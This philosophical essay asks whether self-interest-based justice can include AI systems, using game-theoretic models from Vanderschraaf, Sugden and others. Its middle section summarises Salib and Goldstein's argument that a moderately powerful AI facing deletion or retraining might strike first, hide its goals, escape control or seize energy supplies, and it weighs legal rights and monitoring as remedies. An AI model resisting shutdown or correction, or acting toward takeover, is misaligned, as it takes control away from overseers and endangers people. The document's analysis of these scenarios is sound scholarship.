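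A norm of exclusion is more likely to last if the excluders benefit from it. James Choy (2013), in *A Theory of Cooperation through Social Division, with Evidence from Nepal*, modelled a society of ranked groups in which people look for long-term partners. They can't see how a potential partner behaved in earlier relationships, but they can see which groups that partner has dealt with. Someone who has dealt with a lower-ranked group becomes known as willing to do so again. That person can replace a partner more easily and so has less to lose by cheating. Other people then cooperate with them less, purely out of self-interest.

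In this model, keeping the groups apart makes each relationship harder to replace, which supports more cooperation within it. Choy tested one implication using informal loans between villagers in Nepal. Members of a caste should lend less to one another when their caste makes up a larger share of the local population, because they can then find new partners more easily. The data fitted this prediction. This supports the link between having few alternative partners and cooperating, but it doesn't directly test whether people punish those who cross group lines.

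The same reasoning could apply to AI, although Choy's groups were made up of people who differed only in rank. If a person can always fall back on AI partners, human partners may see that person as less committed and keep their distance. They would not have to dislike AI to do this, and it would not be a sacrifice for them.

But a person with good AI partners also has less to fear from losing human ones. Basu considers a kingdom with an outer province whose people want nothing that the inner province sells. They refuse to pay the king because losing trade with the inner province would not hurt them. If AI systems could supply much of what people now get from one another, ostracism would do less harm, and the d in Basu's formula would fall. If d fell below the gain from including AI, and no direct punishment made up the difference, the rule would no longer deter anyone.

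## The view that the powerless can be included

If people can punish one another for dealing fairly with AI, they can also punish those who treat it unfairly. If they did, an AI's inability to defend itself would matter much less. Philosophers have examined this possibility in a debate about people too ill or disabled to contribute to what their society produces.

### The vulnerability objection

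Theories of justice as mutual advantage start from the idea that people who make something together have a claim to it and outsiders don't. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta*, gives the example of five people who grow tomatoes together because each is bad at some part of the work. If a stranger who did none of the work asks for tomatoes, the growers would be generous to give some away, but the stranger can't call it unjust if they refuse.

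According to the vulnerability objection, a theory built on this idea fails the people who most need justice. "Vulnerable" here means people who will always, or almost always, need more from the common stock than they can add to it, as a person with a severe disability from birth may. The definition is narrow because everybody depends on others, and nearly everybody is at times too young, too old or too ill to work. If justice consists of the rules that contributors adopt for their own benefit, vulnerable people seem to have no claim under it.

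Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out another way a person can be vulnerable. If someone can't harm or inconvenience others, the others have no selfish reason to restrain themselves toward that person. Hume's weak creatures were vulnerable in this sense, and so is an AI that always works, however much it produces.

Vanderschraaf defends the same kind of theory as Gauthier but denies that it has to exclude the vulnerable. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argued that this objection depends on an extra premise, which he called the Contribution Requirement, that limits the benefits of justice to those who can and do contribute. He thought the theory could do without this premise.

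His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) lists the conditions he thinks the theory does need. In Eriksson's summary, people's interests partly conflict, and the rules leave every contributor better off than if nobody followed them. People can also expect restraint from others if they keep the rules, and can expect to lose it if they break them. These conditions cover people who contribute and people who refuse to, but don't settle how to treat someone who can do neither. A society could therefore decide to give that person a share without abandoning mutual advantage.

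### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf constructed the Provider-Recipient game to show that self-interested people could live by such a rule. Members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round and no known final round. One member of each pair, chosen at random, is the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient.

Recipients can be active or passive. An active recipient can accept the provider's offer or destroy the whole good by rejecting it, as in an ultimatum game. A passive recipient can do nothing, so the provider's decision is final, as in a dictator game. An ordinary member takes all of these roles at different times. The passive rounds represent periods such as childhood and illness.

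Members also have a standing, either innocent or guilty, which depends on how they have behaved as providers:

- A provider offers half to an innocent partner, active or passive, and nothing to a guilty one.
- A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, even a generous offer.

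Someone who is always passive never makes an offer and so never becomes guilty. Under these rules that person receives half of the good in every round.

Vanderschraaf found that ordinary members do better if providers share with everyone than if they share only with active recipients or with nobody. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a member is a provider in half of all rounds, an active recipient in a quarter and a passive recipient in a quarter, and that providers meet both kinds of recipient equally often. Suppose also that the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth the square root of one half, or about 0.71, so the first half matters more than the second.

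| Providers share with | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 |
| Active recipients only | 0.60 |
| Nobody | 0.50 |

Members are in effect insuring themselves. They give up something in good rounds, when they need it less, and receive it in bad rounds, when they need it more. If half the good were worth half as much as the whole, all three rules would give an average of 0.50, and a purely self-interested member would not care which rule the community had.

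A provider who meets a passive partner is still tempted to keep everything, because the partner can't object. Keeping everything gains the provider an extra 0.29 in that round but makes the provider guilty. From then on, other providers offer the guilty provider nothing, and active recipients reject every offer the guilty provider makes. The guilty provider then earns only as a provider matched with passive recipients, which averages 0.25 a round instead of 0.71. Sharing is therefore the better choice when the discount factor δ is at least 0.39, and sharing with everyone is then an equilibrium.

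It looks doubtful that an active recipient would reject a generous offer from a guilty provider, as the punishment requires. The recipient loses by rejecting it, and the rules as listed here don't penalize accepting it. If recipients instead accept whatever they can get, a guilty member can keep the good in every round as a provider, for an average of 0.50, but still receives nothing as a recipient. Sharing then remains worthwhile if δ is at least about 0.59. Providers will readily refuse guilty recipients, because each refusal saves them half the good.

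Members of a real community would differ in how often they were passive and whom they met. Vanderschraaf considered an unlucky person who has to give to a passive recipient, who cannot reject a bad offer, every time they are a provider. Eriksson reports that even this person does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, if they are passive themselves more than 29.29% of the time.

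The values in the example above give the same figure for someone who is a provider in every active round. If a proportion p of this person's rounds are passive, sharing with everyone gives them 0.7071 in every round, while sharing only with active recipients gives them 1 in active rounds and 0 in passive ones, for an average of 1 − p. Sharing with everyone is therefore better when p is more than 0.2929. If half the good were worth only half as much as the whole, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

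The threshold is therefore how much a contributor must expect to need help before they gain from a general duty to help. It does not apply to someone who is always passive, because that person gains from inclusion in any case. Whether the others gain from including that person is a harder question.

### Mutual aid among ten workers

Sugden uses a simpler model, the Mutual Aid Game, in which the answer is easier to see. He based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or injured to earn, the others took up a voluntary collection.

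Suppose a group has ten members, and in each round one of them, picked at random, is sick. Each of the others can make a gift that costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick member. Everyone starts in good standing. Under the rule, the others help a sick member only if that member is in good standing. A member who fails to make a required gift loses good standing and regains it by making the next required gift.

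Now suppose that two of the ten can never give, though they fall sick as often as anyone else. The rule could treat them as always in good standing, or it could leave them out. A contributor is sick in one round in ten and receives seven gifts worth 21 in total, which averages 2.1 a round. If the rule covers everyone, the contributor gives in the other nine rounds and gives up an average of 0.9 a round. If it leaves out the two, that average falls to 0.7.

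| Scheme | Each of the eight contributors | Each of the two who cannot give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Leave the two out | 1.4 | 0 |

Both schemes can sustain themselves. Under the scheme that helps everyone, a contributor who refuses to give saves 1 immediately but risks falling sick before regaining good standing. Complying is worthwhile when δ is at least about 0.45. The scheme that leaves the two out works when δ is at least about 0.42. Under that scheme, nobody punishes a contributor for helping one of the two, but the contributor gives up 1 and gets nothing in return.

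So each scheme is a convention, one of several possible equilibria that people follow because they expect others to. The contributors prefer the excluding scheme, which gives each of them 0.2 more a round. The including scheme creates more total value, 14.4 a round against 11.2, but the two who can't repay receive all of the extra value and a little more.

The number of non-contributors such a scheme can support is also limited. If six members were unable to give, the remaining four would gain nothing on average from helping everyone, and the scheme would fail.

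Vanderschraaf presented his game as evidence that obligations to vulnerable people can be part of justice as mutual advantage. Sugden agrees that the including rule can be a convention, but thinks it "self-evident" that the relationship between the eight and the two isn't mutually advantageous. He asks how a practice of mutual aid might begin. Two farmers who each need help with the harvest could agree to help each other, and the practice could spread from there. But a farmer would have no selfish reason to make such an agreement with somebody who could never help in return.

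### Whether contributors would include those who never contribute

Eriksson grants that Vanderschraaf has explained why people who contribute different amounts might share equally. That is a substantial result, since earlier theories often assumed that everyone was much alike. Her objection is that once contributors can tell who is permanently passive, they can exclude those people and still share with one another through illness and old age, dividing the same amount among fewer people.

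She also thinks the system of guilt and innocence begs the question. The folk theorem shows, roughly, that self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour with the right punishments. Vanderschraaf's system punishes people who refuse a permanently passive partner, but he doesn't explain why self-interested contributors would set up punishments that leave them worse off than an available alternative.

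In her later article, Eriksson finds only two selfish reasons for continuing to share with such people. The contributors might be unable to identify them, or identifying them might cost more than excluding them would save. She rejects both reasons because severe illness and disability are often easy to observe, and much public support is aimed specifically at people who have them. A government could therefore remove that support with little administrative trouble.

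Several philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion by broadening what counts as a contribution. They suggest that vulnerable people can contribute by giving love, trusting others or obeying the law. Eriksson replies that this makes a person's share depend on how much others value their love or fear the crimes they could commit. People who can't do much damage would get little for obeying the law, and people with the means to blackmail others would do best.

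Her objection applies most strongly when people are choosing a rule from scratch. If the ten workers already follow a rule of helping everyone, no contributor can gain by refusing alone to help the two who can't give, because that contributor would lose their own good standing. The eight contributors would have to change the rule together, which they could do in one conversation if they can talk to each other. Contributors in a large society might never change it if nobody is sure what the others would accept.

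Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections that critics often run together: that a society based on mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable at all, that it can't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first objection, because one working example is enough to show that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes the second, so the theory's defenders have to argue that a theory of justice doesn't need to guarantee protection. He leaves the third to further research into the conditions that make inclusion more or less likely.

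Jeppe von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, is troubled by the lack of a guarantee. He accepts that the game shows that concern for the vulnerable is possible in some situations, but the objection was that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. A permanently passive person is lucky to live under the including convention, and under the other convention would have no complaint that the theory could recognise.

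Even under the including convention, it may be unclear to whom the contributors owe their gifts. Van Schoelandt notes that people might pass benefits to the vulnerable because they owe it to one another. For example, if a worker gives to a permanently sick colleague to keep good standing with the other seven, the colleague gets the money but may have no right to demand it.

Sugden thinks self-interest can't explain how inclusion starts, and offers two other explanations. The first uses Hume's observation that a general rule tends to reach "beyond those instances, from which it arose". People who are used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute can easily come to read it as meaning that everyone should contribute if they can. The second is humanity. The eight have set up insurance that is vitally important to each of them, and it would be inhumane to deny it to two colleagues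 who, through no fault of their own, can't contribute.

Once a rule that includes the powerless is in place, each contributor then has a selfish reason to comply. Sugden adds that people resent it when somebody deliberately disappoints an expectation they had good reason to hold, and that bystanders who follow the same rule sympathise with those who were let down. On Hume's account, a moral obligation consists of feelings of this kind. It seems to Sugden to matter little whether the rule is also a rule of justice.

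Eriksson disagrees, arguing that the label matters because a charge of injustice is more serious than a charge of meanness, and because people who have to appeal to others' goodwill are in a weaker position than people who can claim a share as their due. But Sugden's account is more useful for predicting which arrangements will last, because he identifies what brings a group inside a rule (sympathy and habit) and what keeps it there (standing with the other contributors).

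### Partial standing for nonhumans

There are possibilities between full membership and complete exclusion. The philosopher Andrew Cohen has argued this for animals within contractarianism, the family of theories that derive morality from what rational parties would agree to. In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008), he holds that the human parties to such an agreement can adopt norms that recognise the moral standing of some animals.

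In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) also defends degrees of moral standing. He argues that contractarianism can support equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require what people ordinarily call "decent treatment". It may also allow some beings more standing than others, but he does not think this has to license oppression.

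Vanderschraaf saw that his argument might reach further than he had intended. Without the Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He concluded that the real danger for the theory was that it "threatens to be too inclusive". This is a danger only in the sense that the theory permits so much. A society can bear the burden of including many kinds of beings, and the theory doesn't specify which ones.

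### What carries over to AI

These writers were concerned with humans and animals. Extending their arguments to AI considerably weakens the self-interested case for inclusion, because Eriksson's objection depends on being able to identify the permanently passive, and a company generally knows which of its workers are software. There may be exceptions online, where a person can't always tell whether a stranger is human. If checking is hard, it may be easier to treat every partner fairly than to sort them.

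The insurance argument fails almost completely for AI. A healthy worker supports the sick partly because they may be sick next year, but no human will ever become an AI system. In the calculation of the 0.2929 threshold, p is the share of time a contributor spends in the position the rule protects. When the rule protects AI, p is 0 for humans. A human would then compare 0.71 under the rule that includes AI with 1 under the rule that excludes it.

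Mutual enforcement can still work. In the previous section, two humans each dealt with an AI and also played a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Suppose the AIs now can't withhold their work, and sharing and taking have the same payoffs as in the original game. The two humans agree to share with the AIs and cooperate with each other. If either human breaches the agreement, both take from the AIs and defect against each other forever.

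With an equal split, this fails at every level of patience. Each human gets 3 from the AI and 3 from the other human, which makes 6. After a breach each gets 5 and 1, which also makes 6, so the punishment costs nothing. But suppose the rule only requires each human to leave the AI 2 and keep 4. Then the payoffs, with 5 from taking and 5 from defecting in the round of the breach, are:

- keep the rule: 7 + 7δ + 7δ² + …
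- break it: 10 + 6δ + 6δ² + …

Breaking the rule brings the same gain and the same later losses as in the excluding version, so the rule is again self-enforcing when δ is at least 3/4. A completely powerless AI gets twice what it would get if the humans simply took. The terms are still unequal, because including the AI uses up some of what the humans gain by cooperating with each other, and in this example that gain is too small to cover an equal split.

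These numbers raise Eriksson's question again. The two humans would each get 8 if they agreed to take from the AIs and keep cooperating with each other, so they need a reason other than their own payoffs to adopt and keep the rule that includes the AIs. Sugden suggests two possible reasons, sympathy and the extension of a familiar rule.

Sympathy is a less secure basis for including AI than for including a disabled colleague. Nobody doubts that the colleague can suffer, but people disagree about whether AI systems have any welfare to protect. Someone who thinks AI systems have none will see nothing inhumane in excluding them.

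The extension of rules may work better for AI than for people who can't contribute. Sugden's workers have to reinterpret their rule before it covers a colleague who never gives, but many AI systems already work, as the original rule requires. In Eriksson's garden, such a system resembles a sixth gardener who did much of the digging and got no tomatoes, rather than the stranger who turns up at harvest time. The intuition that those who contribute have a claim to a share supports this gardener's claim. Excluding such a system is exploitation rather than the neglect involved in excluding someone who can't contribute.

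But justice as mutual advantage doesn't clearly forbid exploitation either. In the share-or-take game, both sides do better even when the human takes in every round than when they have no dealings, so the theory needs a further principle to determine how much more the AI should get. Exploitation also brings a larger gain than neglect. Each of Sugden's contributors saves 0.2 a round by leaving out the two workers who can't give, while a human gains an extra 2 by taking from a working AI instead of sharing equally with it.

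## The view that exclusion of capable AI undermines itself

The AI systems considered so far could at most withhold their work. A more capable system might escape its owner's control or attack the people trying to shut it down, so excluding it would carry a risk that excluding the weak does not. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this risk gives humans a selfish reason to grant AI systems some legal rights. Their argument depends only on how a system with goals would behave, not on whether AI can suffer or deserves anything.

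This view concerns an AI whose goals partly conflict with human goals and that can anticipate what humans will do. The AI is also moderately powerful, meaning that humans can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of defeating them. Humans can switch off a weaker system, and a far stronger one may need nothing from them.

### Property outside the law

Under current law, an AI system has no rights or duties. The company that made it owns it and may copy, alter or delete it, and the courts and police protect that right. Salib and Goldstein call this a "state of nature" because the law protects everyone in the relationship except the AI.

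The company has a commercial reason to retrain or delete an AI whose goals overlap with its own by only 40 per cent, because a replacement with 80 per cent overlap would be worth much more. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, since it can't pursue its goals after deletion. Governments would probably side with the company, so the AI has a reason to disempower them too. The company therefore keeps the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

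The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| (humans, AIs) | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are schematic and reflect the assumptions that a winner gains the resources the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that fighting destroys resources, most of all when both sides fight. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side attacks and gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

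The threat of later retaliation can't deter an attack here, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help either, since it already expects to be deleted.

### A right not to be deleted

One response would be to forbid humans to delete an AI needlessly or rewrite its goals. People who worry about AI suffering propose similar protections. The owner could still make the AI work for human ends all day. Humans would then choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI would choose between attacking and obeying.

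| (humans, AIs) | AIs attack | AIs obey |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this version of the model, the only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AIs and for the AIs to obey, and both sides do better than they would in a war. This is an exploitative form of exclusion, so exclusion does not undermine itself here. It would even be dangerous for humans to stop exploiting the AIs, because the AIs would then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

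Salib and Goldstein don't think humans can rely on this arrangement. For it to hold, the AIs must get more than 1,000, or they will attack, and the humans must get more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone. The total must therefore be more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack in the original game is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to divide, and no version of the right can work.

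They also doubt that humans would keep the promise. Anything AIs gain from the right is something humans could otherwise take, so humans always have a reason to break the promise, especially if they expect AIs to become stronger. An AI that expects humans to break it will attack while it can.

### How trade could make peace pay

Their own proposal starts with contracts. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. No court would enforce this deal today, and the AI's owner could forbid it or keep the proceeds.

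Without enforcement, such an exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the deal, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation so that each gets 2 instead, both sides do best by keeping the deal.

A contract between humans and AIs couldn't rule out war, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, and the parties can keep making them. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000, more than it could have gained by attacking and ending the trade.

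An AI would also need property rights, or anyone could seize what it earned. It would need the right to sue people who harm it, because otherwise a human could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted an offer. Corporations already have all these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve their own abilities or to keep their activities private, since each of these could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure contracts without political rights, partly because a government that took everything from them would lose the benefits of their trade.

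As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they concern human groups that had broadly similar abilities and did not own one another.

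Legal rights might also make AI systems more open about their goals. An AI that is too weak to win a war but might be retrained has a reason to hide its goals or try to escape. If it could earn money and spend it on those goals, for example by buying paperclips, it could pursue them in public.

The objection is that an AI might gain from breaking the law whatever rights it has. If owning property gets it more paperclips, owning property and committing fraud may get it even more. Most people never seriously look for such opportunities because they care about fitting in and being respected, and an AI might not. Supporters of AI rights can point to corporations, which pursue their own interests single-mindedly and still mostly find it profitable to obey the law. But the same would hold for AIs only if they couldn't corrupt or outwit the courts and police, so a society that granted them these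 rights would still have to monitor them.

### How much patience and trust the model needs

The figure of 1,667 deals leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. An endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. Frequent trade makes this threshold easier to meet. Players who make one deal a day need to value next year at about 80 per cent of this year, while those who make one deal a year need to value it at 99.94 per cent.

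The article's appendix works through a shorter, three-round game in which an honoured deal is worth 4 to each side, a one-sided attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and a mutual attack is worth 2 to each side. Three honoured deals bring in 12, which is more than 10. However, this calculation treats 10 as the attacker's total and leaves out what it earned in earlier rounds. If players keep their earlier gains, one who attacks in the third round earns 8 from the first two deals and 10 from the attack, for a total of 18. Both players would then attack in the last round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. The article acknowledges elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

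Even in an endless game, war remains an equilibrium. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to attack otherwise. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but they think the large gains from trade make cooperation the rational choice. One test they use is risk dominance. In a game like this, the risk-dominant option is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or attack.

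By that test, the total value of trade to each side must exceed 6,000. Against an opponent equally likely to attack or trade, attacking brings in an average of 3,000 (half of 5,000 plus half of 1,000), while trading brings in half the value of the trade. If trade is worth 5,001, a player should trade only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other side won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. In the appendix, the two options tie at 6 each.

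When the gains from trade are modest, what each side expects of the other matters a great deal. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help even if they didn't change anyone's payoffs, because passing such a law would show AIs that humans intended to trade.

### Changing capability and the timing of rights

As AIs improve, they might no longer need human labor. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even when one side is better at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable tasks.

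This works only if humans don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. Humans don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy could do better by taking the power supply and leaving humans without it.

Rights might also make AIs more dangerous by letting them build up wealth and power. Salib and Goldstein argue that this matters only for moderately powerful AIs, which might use their rights to become overwhelmingly powerful. Rights make little difference to the danger from a system that humans can easily control, or from one that can already defeat them without suffering losses. To limit the risk, they suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest requiring AIs to disclose how they use computing power. An AI with contracts and property would have something to lose if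 it broke these rules. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple chip production if AIs attacked.

They conclude that, at worst, rights only delay a war that would otherwise have come at once. That conclusion depends on their assumption that war is almost certain without rights. If humans could safely control such systems for another decade and use the time to learn how to give AI better goals, granting rights early would give up a valuable opportunity.

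They advise granting rights before AIs become moderately powerful, and preferably much earlier. Humans could exploit a weak AI, so by choosing to trade with it they give something up and show that they are sincere. The best time might be as soon as AIs can use the rights for their own benefit. Similarly, courts let children cancel most contracts because children would often agree to bad ones.

Humans might then find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein think this is a small risk, because if some AIs did something terrible, people would quickly unite against them and the rights would not prevent people from acting. But this answer makes the original promise less credible. An AI that had done nothing wrong could lose its rights because of what another AI did, and it would have to consider that when deciding whether to keep the peace.

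### Other games and more players

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting point might already be a stag hunt or a game of Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of these games to escape.

The starting point could easily be different if humans and AIs already depend on each other. If AIs run supply chains and power grids while humans maintain the data centres, for example, an attacker would destroy much of what it hoped to seize. If a one-sided attack is worth 2,500 instead of 5,000 to whichever side attacks, leaving each other alone becomes an equilibrium even without legal rights.

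Dependence can keep the peace only if humans and AIs depend on each other. If the value of attacking falls only for humans, the AIs still do better by attacking, regardless of what humans do, and humans who realise this will attack too. A newly built AI may depend heavily on its developer's hardware and staff but later find other sources of both, so a peace based on dependence may not last.

Each side may also have options besides attacking or ignoring the other. An AI could make itself so useful that people would lose a lot by removing it. A government could release computing power to an AI in stages, as long as it followed agreed rules, and keep control of the hardware. Both sides might prefer this to war, even though the AI would get only as much as it could bargain for by being useful.

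Treating humanity as a single player hides a conflict of interest that the article itself describes. An AI company gains from shutting down a disobedient system, and the public bears most of the risk. The company might therefore attack even when humans as a whole would do better by trading. A law could stop it, but the company would lose the most from that law and so has a reason to lobby against it.

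The AIs may not be a single player either. Copies with the same goals might act together, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. But if many AIs have different goals and none could win a war alone, each may be as easy to exclude as a weak AI unless they can organise.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion to the article, makes an economic case for the same rights. It describes AI without rights as unfree labour, and argues that unfree workers make less effort, innovate less and often end up in the wrong jobs. It cites research estimating that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 per cent.

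But it also points out that serfdom and slavery were often very profitable for the owners, who had the power to maintain them for a long time. So exclusion can make a society poorer without causing it to collapse. The claim that exclusion undermines itself therefore depends mainly on the danger of conflict, which applies only to AIs strong enough to threaten humans and weak enough to want to trade with them. This danger also doesn't apply to AIs that developers have successfully designed to want nothing for themselves.

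### Peace on what terms

The model assumes, without explanation, that humans and AIs split the gains from each deal equally, at 3 each. They share 6 when both keep the deal, and each gets 1 without it, so any split that gives each more than 1 leaves both better off than no deal.

Suppose the AI gets 1.1 from each deal and humans get 4.9. The AI now needs 4,546 deals to earn more than 5,000, or, with discounting, a discount factor above 0.99978. If it is patient enough, it will still prefer trade to war. Courts could enforce every contract and protect all the AI's property while the AI received less than a fifth of the value. The opposite split, with 4.9 for the AI, would be just as stable if humans were equally patient.

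Under the folk theorem, repeated trade makes a fair peace possible, but also many unfair ones. Greater patience widens this range, because an AI that values the future more will accept worse terms to avoid a war.

Another of the article's examples has the same gap. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent on average. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 per cent, including 59 per cent for humans and 41 per cent for AIs, or the reverse.

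Legal rights would probably still improve the AI's terms. An AI that can sell its work to anyone has a better outside option than one that must deal with its owner, and competing buyers could bid up the price. But if many copies of an AI offer the same work, competition among them could push the price down to little more than the cost of running another copy. Humans would also own nearly all the computers at the start, and could tax whatever the AIs earned. The argument gives humans a reason not to take everything, but it does not imply that the terms would be fair.

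### A growing population of claimants

Copying an AI takes far less time and effort than raising a child. If every copy had rights, AIs could soon outnumber humans as rights holders. They would have wealth, and people might come to think it unjust to deny them the vote. Once they had enough political power, they could remove the laws that protected humans. Critics who reason backwards from this outcome conclude that humans should not grant AIs the first rights, and perhaps should not build AIs that could claim them.

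One reply is to limit the number of AI copies. Salib and Goldstein accept that unrestricted copying could destroy the incentives for peace, so they would deny AIs a right to reproduce. But companies could also profit from making more copies, so the limit would have to apply to humans too.

Another reply is that humans could become richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrank. If total wealth grew tenfold and the human share fell to 30 per cent, humans would have three times as much as before. Windfall Trust uses similar reasoning. If AIs with rights consumed half of all resources, humans would still be better off once faster growth had made the economy more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree AI. If rights raised annual growth from 2 to 3 per cent, that would take about 71 years.

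Supporters also argue that property rights would slow the growth of the AI population, because new AIs would have to pay for scarce computing power and energy. Critics answer that whoever creates an AI may benefit immediately while most of the burden falls on later generations. They add that people want self-government as well as wealth, and that a rich human minority in a society run by AIs would no longer govern itself.

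Windfall Trust proposes taxing large concentrations of wealth, whether humans or AIs hold them, and redistributing the money. That would protect humans only as long as they controlled the tax system. Denying AIs the vote might preserve that control, though wealthy AIs could look for other ways to influence politics.

The measures that answer this objection also make inclusion less equal. Under the rules Salib and Goldstein favour, an AI could sign contracts, own property and sue, but would have no right to reproduce, improve its own abilities or keep its affairs private.

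## Whether the line between humans and AI is a natural focal point

When several arrangements between humans and AI could be stable, which one suits a person depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Something has to align those expectations, and a conspicuous difference between the parties may be enough, even if it is not a good reason for the arrangement.

### Obvious answers and precedents

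In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. He asked an informal sample of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He called such an answer a focal point. People converge on it because it stands out to all of them, and each expects the others to notice it too.

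Many other places would have worked as well as the station. Schelling later told Steelman (2005, *Thomas Schelling*) that many of the people he had asked were Yale students. Most New England colleges then admitted only men or only women, so couples often met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. When he asked students the same question decades later, almost none of them named the station. A focal point can therefore disappear when people's circumstances change.

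An option is also more likely to be a focal point if it is the only one of its kind. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, two people had to find each other in an area with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

The philosopher David Lewis used the same idea to explain lasting customs in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. On that account, a convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem. A group may first solve the problem by luck, by agreement or because one answer stands out. That solution then stands out the next time because it worked before, so people repeat it and expect others to do the same. Each repetition strengthens the expectation, even after everyone has forgotten how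 the practice began. For example, everyone in the United States drives on the right, though the left would work as well (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

It isn't obvious which precedent applies to AI. People own machines, pay workers, sign contracts with companies and protect animals from cruelty while still owning them. An AI system resembles each of these in some way, and people would treat it differently depending on which precedent they followed.

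### Why an irrelevant label can carry unequal terms

People can coordinate on a focal point even when it favours one side. In one of Schelling's games, three players each have one of the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three letters in any order. If the three lists match, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Nine of the 12 As, 10 of the 12 Bs and 14 of the 16 Cs used alphabetical order, though it has nothing to do with what anyone deserves.

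Writing ABC was in the Cs' own interest. In this sample, the chance that a randomly chosen A and B would both write ABC was 9/12 × 10/12, or about 63 per cent, so a C who wrote ABC could expect about 63 cents. A C who put C first could expect at most about 13 cents, because even if all the remaining As and Bs had written that same order, the three lists would have matched only about 4 per cent of the time.

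A visible difference between humans and AI systems can support an unequal split. Suppose a human and an AI have to divide 6, and each names a claim without consulting the other. If the claims add up to 6 or less, each gets what it claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. If neither can tell who is the human and who is the AI, any rule has to give both the same instruction, and the best such rule is to claim 3. If both can see the difference, the rule can be that humans claim 5 and AI systems claim 1. An AI that expects the human to claim 5 would get nothing by claiming more than 1, and a human who expects the AI to claim 1 can't do better than claiming 5.

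The opposite rule, under which the AI gets 5, would be just as stable. The label matters only because both sides can see it, and it doesn't have to indicate who did the work or who needs the proceeds.

Precedent would probably decide which side the label favours. In another of Schelling's games, one player had a sheet marked with an X and the other had a blank sheet, and each could change their sheet or leave it alone. They won money only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X, in which case its holder got $3 and the other player got $2. Most players on both sides left their sheets alone, 18 of 22 with the X and 14 of 19 with the blank. People already own AI systems and keep what they produce, so continuing to do so is equivalent to leaving the sheets alone.

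Humans also have to coordinate with one another. If one human might punish another for including AI, each has to guess which rule the other is following. Even if they have never discussed it, both can at least see that they are human and the AIs are not.

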